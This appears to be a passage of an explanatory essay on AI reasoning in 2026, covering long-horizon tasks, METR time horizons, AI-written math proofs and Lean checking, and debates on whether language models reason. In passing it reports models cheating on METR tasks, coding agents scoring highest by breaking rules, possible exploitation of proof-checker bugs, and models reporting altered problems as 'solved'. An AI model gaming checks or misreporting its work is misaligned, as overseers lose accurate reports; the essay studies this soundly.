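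The experiment also shows a drawback of splitting a task into the smallest possible steps. Making a separate call for each move prevents old errors from spreading, but it gives the model too little context to notice new ones. When GPT-5.2 got the first move in a sequence right, it usually got the following moves right too.

### Long tasks in 2026

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The model had to call simple calculation tools 196 times in the right order, copying four large numbers from one call to the next. One wrong digit makes the final fingerprint wrong. On one provider's service, 34 runs produced a fingerprint and 21 of those were correct, which is equivalent to about 99.75% accuracy per call. That figure leaves out another 71 runs there, including abandoned trial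 runs, that never produced a fingerprint.

Some failures followed a pattern that random slips would not produce. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 of the procedure straight to round 48. Its success rate also collapsed when the software removed its earlier thoughts between calls. This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues' finding that removing history helps. The difference may be that their running total was already in the latest answer, whereas the MD5 model used its earlier thoughts to keep track of its place. When the software moved the same thoughts from the model's reasoning channel into its visible replies, the model still failed, usually within the first 24 calls.

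The leading models of late 2026 still lose accuracy over long chains in some harder tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which each event has to set off the next. On sequences of 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the latter working inside Anthropic's coding tool, scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked inside OpenAI's coding tool. As with the tower, performance depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

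METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time. Unlike Apple's puzzles, METR's tasks are mostly software tasks in which an agent can often test its work and fix mistakes, so a long horizon doesn't require a tiny error rate at every step.

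Sinha and colleagues cite an early METR estimate that the 50% horizon was doubling every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. The trend doesn't seem to depend on the exact set of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

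By mid-2026, METR was struggling to find tasks that were long enough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. The estimated horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

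*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's next update, found that the abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Models kept improving on work that a program can check, such as coding. But when the models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No simulator can replay the steps of tasks like these and identify the first mistake.

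## Research mathematics: major proofs and plain mistakes

A program can check every step of a mathematical argument if someone writes the argument in a language the program can read. Language models solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics in 2026, and mathematicians accepted several of the proofs within days because programs had checked them. The models' unchecked work still contained plain mistakes, including a wrong sign.

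### What AI proved in 2026

Around the start of August, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems. The tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September the company announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger version on 20 November, as Williams reports, but Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis overshadowed it the same day.

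The Riemann hypothesis states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below x can differ from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). An OpenAI model had proved a weaker limit of roughly x^(7/8) in October (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The Riemann hypothesis would lower this to roughly x^(1/2). For primes below 10^24, the two limits are about 10^21 and 10^12.

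Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a matrix's permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. This isn't true of the determinant, although the two formulas look almost the same. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that both proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

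People contributed very different amounts to these results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises press reports that Alpöge, a number theorist, guided Claude through months of repeated work. That proof is evidence of what an expert and a model can achieve together, but it provides little evidence of what the model would have done alone.

### 4,000 problems and 722 manuscripts

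OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is better evidence of what a model can do with little help. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

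The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. This is an extraordinary rate for open research problems, many of them famous, but the model did not fully solve about 94% of what it attempted.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used a construction from it. Pupils make the same kind of error in school algebra, and it can go unnoticed in a long paper because everything after it may follow correctly. None of the three manuscripts came with computer-checkable code.

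Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they describe as normal in research mathematics. The total of 17 out of 722 includes only the errors that someone had found in the first few days, so it isn't an error rate. Some of the papers also depend on one another, so a single error could invalidate several results, as the sign error did. For example, Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether any procedure can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, and the model's proof about it relies on two other new papers from the release.

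Published proofs are a selected sample, so readers need OpenAI's figure of 4,000 attempts to judge the successes. A reader who saw only the 372 results might conclude that the model solves most problems it tries. In August OpenAI had not given the number of attempts behind its ten solutions, as Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog. He wanted to know how many other problems the company had spent money on without solving.

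Selection also affects how much computing each result appears to need. If the failed attempts in October took as long as the successful ones, OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing per result as the three-hour average suggests. The choice of problems matters too. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. Only ten of the October proofs came with their prompts, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

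### How checking turns rare successes into reliable results

A process that usually fails can still produce reliable results if something separates its successes from its failures. Suppose each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.05 of producing a correct proof, the chance that at least one of n = 60 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. On average, three of the 60 proofs are correct and 57 are wrong. Majority voting can't find the correct ones, because they are a small minority and two long proofs are rarely the same. Finding them takes a verifier that judges each proof separately.

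How much anyone can trust the accepted proofs depends on how often the verifier lets a wrong one through. If it accepts every correct proof and a share f of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted proofs that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The table uses p = 0.05.

| Share of wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|
| 100% (no checking) | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
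| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% |

Even if a verifier catches 99% of wrong proofs, about one in six of the proofs it accepts is wrong, because it checks so many wrong ones. The problem is worse on a question the model can't solve. If the model makes 60 wrong attempts and the verifier has a 1% chance of accepting each, there is a 45% chance that it accepts at least one. More attempts help only if the verifier is strict. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's coding agents had the same problem, since the seven highest scores all came from runs that broke the rules.

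The 95% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent and that every problem has the same 5% chance of being solved on each attempt. If the model solves the same 5% of problems every time, it solves no more in 60 attempts than in one. Real sets of problems probably fall between these two cases, as the mixture of random and repeated errors on elementary questions suggests.

### What Lean guarantees

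Lean is the proof checker that mathematicians use most. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that a computer has checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Authors can cite results from Mathlib, Lean's library of nearly 300,000 theorems, instead of proving everything from scratch.

Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that AI had written in 11 days. The AI was translating a proof that mathematicians already had, but translation this fast makes it practical to check new proofs as well.

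A proof that passes Lean's check is only as useful as the statement it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean using its natural numbers, but those include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false. Lean would still accept it as well formed, but no proof could pass, so someone would discover the mistake. Accidentally writing conditions that no numbers can satisfy is more dangerous, because the statement is then trivially true and a short proof will pass without establishing anything of interest.

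Xena recommends asking four questions about any formal proof, especially one that AI has written:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, but about 38 of 290 theorems with code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, while its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it covered the main theorem.

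The first question can be hard even for experts. The AI company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and one commentator had not met anyone who had carefully checked them. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

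The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because Mathlib already contained its statement, which experts had examined. A day after the proof was published, the Lean and Mathlib communities, the volunteers and developers behind the software, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof passed all four tests. Dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines of code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the one stated in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

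They used several checkers because any single one can have bugs. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being told to. He responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, which the community then used on the Riemann proof.

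Lean checks that a proof is correct but does not explain it. Torres notes that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge released only the code. Mathematicians can be sure that the theorem is true but may need years to distill the ideas and understand why.

### Which problems models solve

In August, a few days after OpenAI's first ten solutions, Gowers (2026) took up this question in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*. Gowers, a leading mathematician, called the results "extraordinarily impressive". But he reasoned that models couldn't yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because if they were, they work so fast that they would have produced many more results.

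Gowers noticed that almost all the most famous problems models had solved involved a counterexample, an object that shows a general claim to be false. One was the first non-sofic group, an infinite structure that finite rearrangements cannot approximate. Models had also found counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture, about when certain functions have an inverse, and the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. He stressed that models could prove difficult general statements too.

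Explaining this pattern requires a definition of "counterexample", which Gowers shows is surprisingly hard to give. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This could be described as a counterexample to the claim that, however large N is, some odd number above N is not such a sum, because Vinogradov showed that a suitable N exists. But nearly all the work lay in proving something about every odd number above N, so nobody would call the result a counterexample. Whether a result counts as one therefore depends on which part of the problem was difficult, not just on the form of the statement.

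Gowers expected the picture to change quickly, and it did. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. Models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, both of which are general statements. Models may still be relatively better at finding counterexamples, because nobody knows how many of the 4,000 original conjectures were false. If only a tenth were, 21% would be a high share.

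In an earlier test from June, the second round of First Proof, four publicly available systems attempted ten research problems. First Proof is run by a team of mathematicians, who collect problems from many fields and pay experts to grade the answers. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems, while the best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. That system used the same ChatGPT model but could query a "council" of other models when it got stuck. The scores are uncertain because the graders accepted proofs with minor, fixable flaws, and some answers were borderline.

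With only ten problems, a difference of two is weak evidence that the council helped. The systems also produced a great deal of unusable text, and the graders spent two intensive days separating the good proofs from it. The June test and the October release used different problems and models, so their success rates are not comparable. In both, however, someone or something outside the model had to pick out the correct proofs.

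### Grading arguments when the answer is already right

If models could check arguments as well as they produce them, they could replace human graders wherever no formal proof is available. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested how well models check arguments on school and competition problems, which are much easier than research mathematics. They took correct solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the right answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a fact from the question or substituted a circular argument. A model could not detect the damage by solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

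Nine reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, graded each solution from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as detecting a flaw. The researchers also gave a set of the school problems to 195 people, each of whom solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

| Task | Accuracy of the nine models | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
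| Accepting a sound solution | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Marking down a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Marking down a flawed solution with the right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

In the last row, the oldest model, o1, scored lowest and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. People were only about six percentage points worse at this kind of grading than at solving. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they saw only the easier problems and the models did worse on the harder ones. A missing step in a simple problem may also seem too minor to penalise, and people scored close to chance on those cases. But the models had been told, through instructions and examples, to mark such gaps down.

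One solution gave no derivation for its claim that the number of toy trucks must be 20 by a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and, in its explanation, credited it with an equation it didn't contain.

Sun and colleagues call this "answer confirmation bias", in which a right answer leads the model to approve the reasoning before it. They tested this in four open models by replacing the internal values for a right final answer with those for a wrong one. The swap changed the models' verdicts in a substantial share of cases, so the answer itself was influencing them. Training probably contributes, because reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for correct answers, and a faulty argument can also lead to a correct answer.

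This weakness matters a great deal for research proofs, where the "answer" is usually a theorem that everyone already suspects is true, so a grader can judge only the argument. If 5% of proofs were correct and a model accepted 17% of the wrong ones, about the best rate in this study, only about 24% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. Errors in real proofs may be easier or harder to spot than the artificial ones in the study. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by a human author claiming to prove the same hypothesis, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Models can evidently help people look for errors, but their approval doesn't establish that a proof is sound.

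### Problems that have no solution

An engineering calculation can be correct but useless if the problem describes something impossible. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version in which one changed fact made it physically impossible. Wu and colleagues' impossible requests had no such valid counterparts.

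In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 millimetres. A gauge reading matches this in the valid version, but in the impossible version it puts the end 2.84 millimetres below its starting position. Each model had to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt gave no warning that a problem might be faulty.

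GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In all 12, the model pointed out the flaw, and in 11 it solved a corrected version and then reported the original as "solved". On the beam problem, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored the reading and gave the solution for a lifted end.

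A helpful engineer might do much the same, and someone who read the whole reply would learn about the faulty gauge. But in five of the 11 replies, the model mentioned the correction only in its prose, so an automated system that read only the status would miss it.

Older models made more basic errors. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3 of the 30 impossible problems, and in 14 cases it ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Models that solved more valid problems did not always reject more impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

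Yang and Wang then retested four models, this time letting them mark a problem as "flawed" and asking them to name the defect. Three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. As in Li and colleagues' car wash experiments, a prompt that encourages suspicion can make a model find faults that aren't there.

### Judging research proposals

Two independent solvers confirmed the correct status of every pair of mechanics problems, but research proposals have no comparable correct status. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November. Two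 newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, although the same model answers nearly 98% of Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions correctly.

The test has only 92 pairs. A model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so even the best result in August is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below chance does not necessarily mean that a model prefers bad proposals. The experts' labels are also uncertain, as the human figure of 77% suggests. Still, newer and generally stronger models showed no sign of improvement.

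Generating many attempts is therefore much less useful for this kind of work than for proofs. Sixty proposals will probably include some better than a typical one, but a model that picks the better of two only 60% of the time can't reliably find them, so experts would have to read all sixty.

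## Whether such a system reasons

A model can help prove a famous theorem and still be unable to reliably pick the better of two research proposals. Some people conclude from the failures that such a model doesn't reason at all, and others conclude from the successes that it must. Each argument has a premise that is more doubtful than it looks.

### The argument from failure

Critics of language models often argue along these lines:

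1. A system that reasons would not fail at easy questions.
2. Language models fail at easy questions.
3. So language models do not reason.

The second premise is still true, although GPT-6.2 Astra now gets only about 2% of Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions wrong. The first is harder to defend. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the right form. But someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

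To find out which kind of failure has occurred, the psychologist Firestone recommends removing whatever might be getting in the way and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they have poor control of their hands, so psychologists tested them with puppet shows instead. The babies looked longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expected things to fall.

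Sometimes the failure remains, as in an experiment Firestone describes in which researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. The networks easily learned other relations, such as whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance on sameness. The test had only two possible answers, and the researchers had ruled out blurred vision as the cause. Firestone takes the failure as a sign of a real difference in ability between those networks and people.

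*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies the distinction to language models. It defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without mentioning knowledge. A test's format can prevent a model from showing this competence. Some models do badly when asked which of two sentences is better English, even though they can track the grammar and give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied".

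Another obstacle is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

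This test distinguishes between the failures in earlier sections. A model that miscounts letters when it answers immediately, but counts them correctly when it writes out the steps, has the ability to count them. Bhatia's network is a clearer case of missing competence, because it failed a one-move sliding-tile puzzle in the usual format.

### Logic problems that people get wrong

Failing an easy question doesn't rule out reasoning, because people can reason and they fail easy questions too. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this with a famous task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

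The answer is D and 7. A D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but nothing on the back of the 3 could. Most people choose D, but they choose 3 much more often than 7. People tend to do better with a familiar rule, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more then correctly check the person drinking beer and the 16-year-old.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new versions of this problem to people and to several models of the time, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both people and models had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. As a group, the people did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. Large models generally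 did better than the people, and they also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones.

The researchers also tested whether people and models could judge an argument without being swayed by how believable its conclusion was. Suppose all students read, and some people who read write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People often accept this argument anyway because the conclusion is believable. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. The models showed the same bias.

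Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree, and sensitive to content, in both people and models. The similarity doesn't show that people and models work in the same way. Models might have copied these mistakes from human writing, or they might rely on believability because most of the text they have to predict is believable. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

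The results refute the strong form of the first premise, that any failure at an easy logic problem shows that a system doesn't reason. The refutation depends only on the mistakes that people make, so it doesn't matter here that the models in the study are old.

### Whether people's mistakes are different

A critic can reply that people's slips are easier to predict and to correct. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the point about prediction in her essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). A person's skill at one task is often a good guide to their skill at similar tasks, but Mitchell argues that this isn't true of current AI, which also makes mistakes that seem bizarre to people. The blog post *Performance and Competence* attributes a related view to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. When a person does something intellectually demanding, we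 can assume they can do many other demanding things, but Brooks thinks we can't assume this about a machine.

Kelly and colleagues' results support Mitchell, because the best models usually solved close variants of the questions they failed. Someone who saw only the correct answers would have no reason to expect the failures.

Yet researchers can predict some of the models' mistakes, and knowing what a model was trained on may help them do so. McCoy and colleagues explained in advance why GPT-4 should do better on ciphers that are common online. In two of Lampinen and colleagues' three tasks, the models were less confident about problems that people took longer to answer.

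People's mistakes can also be hard to correct. Wason warned participants not to assume that the rule also worked in reverse, and gave them examples and explanations, but very few then answered completely correctly. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the abstract version. But a person who eventually understands the mistake may remember it the next week, while a correction to a chatbot often lasts only for that conversation, unless the system saves notes or its developers retrain it.

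The difference identified in the reply is therefore real, and it matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a model. But the argument from failure still doesn't work. A person with an unusual education might also surprise an examiner by missing something elementary, and nobody would conclude that the person never reasons.

Mitchell's conclusion is more careful than that argument. She accepts that AI systems can assist or even replace human intelligence in some domains, but thinks that any internal models of the world they have "are not like ours". In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* reported that she regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and thinks we lack adequate ways to measure it. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals.

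### The argument from success

The opposite argument starts from the new proofs. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so Claude can't have recalled the proof from its training text. Claude and the mathematician guiding it must therefore have reasoned it out.

Luck cannot plausibly explain a language model's correct proofs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible texts of 100 tokens, so a program that generated texts at random and passed each one to a proof checker would practically never find a useful proof. Something in the model must make useful steps far more probable than chance would, and the question is whether that something is reasoning.

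The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone can't settle such questions, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine could answer as well as an intelligent person just by looking up the conversation so far and giving the stored reply.

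Philosophers still disagree about whether such a system reasons. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a similar split over the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Some people think that language models have passed and therefore show signs of thinking, others that they have passed without being intelligent, and others that they haven't passed.

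Block's machine is far too large to build. Even a table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need nearly 10^20 entries, many millions of times the number of weights in a model. A model that can add any two such numbers must be calculating in some way, though it may be combining many smaller memorised facts, as the addition studies found.

Block's argument matters in practice because the same answer can come from different processes, which may then give different answers to the next question. For small sums, researchers have changed an intermediate value inside a model and seen the answer change to match, which is direct evidence about the process. A proof checked in Lean is evidence about the result, because Lean confirms that each line follows from earlier ones but not that the model wrote it for that reason.

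### Proof by approximate retrieval

The argument from success also assumes that a model must either recall a proof or reason it out. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, proposes a third possibility, which he calls approximate retrieval. On his view, a language model produces text that resembles its training text from similar contexts, rather than returning an exact record as a database does. It can therefore produce a new proof without reasoning. The model can still be very useful, because it can propose many candidates and a separate verifier can pick out the correct ones.

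If Kambhampati is right, accuracy should depend on how familiar a problem looks. Marcus's 2024 blog post *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* cites work by Kambhampati's team in which OpenAI's o1 did fairly well on small problems and much worse on larger ones. Noise in each step would explain that result equally as well as approximate retrieval does, because larger problems take more steps. A better test would keep the number of steps the same and change only how familiar the problem looks.

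Researchers have tested language models on puzzles about strings of letters. For example, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then put the alphabet in a new order and found that the models did worse. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

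Webb and colleagues replied that the new alphabet requires the model to count positions, which models of the time did badly without running a program. Millière and Rathkopf, who review the dispute, think this could explain the gap. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. The experiment changed both the amount of counting and the familiarity of the letters, so it can't show which change caused the errors.

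Approximate retrieval is a less convincing account of a long and original proof. A model that chooses a known technique, adapts it to a new problem and then builds on the result is deriving conclusions through steps that depend on one another. That is reasoning by the definition given at the start, even if each technique came from the training text. A supporter of Kambhampati's view could call the whole process retrieval, but mathematicians also reuse techniques they have seen before, so the word would then cover much of what they do.

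### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's research group has tested directly whether models get right answers for the right reasons. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 visual puzzles meant to be easy for people. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to change a new grid in the same way. In the main version, the models received the grids as tables of numbers, with a different number for each colour. They also had to state the rule they had found.

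OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6% of the puzzles when it could run programs, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended idea or didn't fit the examples. For people, the figure was about 7%.

In one puzzle, where numbers stand for colours, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a rule that found the least common numbers, sorted them and took the second smallest. The rule happened to give the right answer, but it could have given a different one if the colours had been numbered differently.

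The comparison with people is imperfect. People saw pictures, and might also have relied on the numbers if they had received tables. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers. It is also uncertain how well a stated rule describes what a model did. The model's grid matched its rule in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, but a rule can match an answer without having produced it, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1.

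Accuracy overstated the models' grasp of the intended ideas when they received tables, but understated it when they received pictures. With pictures and programs available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for 23.5% and produced the correct grid for 5.8%. These models often recognised the pattern but couldn't apply it, partly because they had trouble working out the size of the grid. All three models date from 2025, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

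An unintended rule isn't evidence that a model failed to reason. Finding a numerical pattern that fits every example takes some inference, and Beger and colleagues say they don't regard such rules as incorrect. Their results are about whether models use the same concepts as people, which affects how well a solution will carry over to new cases and whether people can follow the model's explanation.

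### Reasoning with noise

A position between the two arguments is that language models reason noisily. A model's steps often depend on one another and roughly follow the right rules. But the steps are inexact, and a familiar answer can lead the model away from the conclusion its steps support. The cipher results fit this description, since GPT-4's accuracy varied with both the distance each letter had to move and the familiarity of the answer.

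Several findings would count against this position. If researchers changed the early steps and the conclusion stayed the same, the steps would not be producing the conclusion. If a model solved familiar problems but failed equally short unfamiliar ones, even after researchers removed obstacles such as counting, approximate retrieval would be a better description. And if mistakes were just as common in short chains as in long ones, noise in each step could not be their main cause.

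Marcus raises a more basic worry, that supporters of language models can dismiss any individual error. He argues that the errors are too broad and systematic to dismiss one by one. His examples include mistakes on school problems that contain irrelevant details, mistakes in multiplying large numbers, and illegal moves in chess. Calling a model "noisy" could likewise excuse any failure if nobody has to say how much noise there is.

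The remedy is to state the error rate before the test. Suppose a supporter claims a model can solve a certain kind of problem but slips on 10% of them. A critic claims the model can't solve them and gets only 5% right, by luck. They write ten new versions of the problem, and we assume the model's results on them are independent.

| Result on ten questions | Probability if the model slips 10% of the time | Probability if it is right 5% of the time |
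|---|---|---|
| Nine right, one wrong | 39% | about 2 in 100 billion |
| All ten wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 60% |

Either result would practically settle the matter. After ten failures, the supporter could still say that the noise was worse than expected, but would have to give up the claim of a 10% error rate. The critic also needs to say in advance what a model can't retrieve, because otherwise "approximate retrieval" can explain away any success.

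Some errors are systematic. If a model recommends walking to the car wash on all ten tries, describing it as a noisy reasoner doesn't explain that answer.

Millière and Rathkopf add a way to test the excuse by looking inside the model. They count a failure as auxiliary, or outside the competence being tested, if it is caused by parts of the model that don't contribute to the model's successes. For example, researchers studied small transformers trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. They found that such a network could develop a general method but still get new sums wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its scores improved once further training removed the memorised answers.

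This standard doesn't excuse all noise. When Qwen3-4B adds long numbers, it estimates each carry imprecisely, and the same estimates produce its correct sums. Its mistakes therefore show the limits of its competence at addition. When Llama 3.1 8B made mistakes about months, it had often calculated the right sum but failed to convert it into a month. So people who hold the noisy-reasoning position should not assume that there is a perfect reasoner behind every mistake, because in some tasks the competence itself is approximate.

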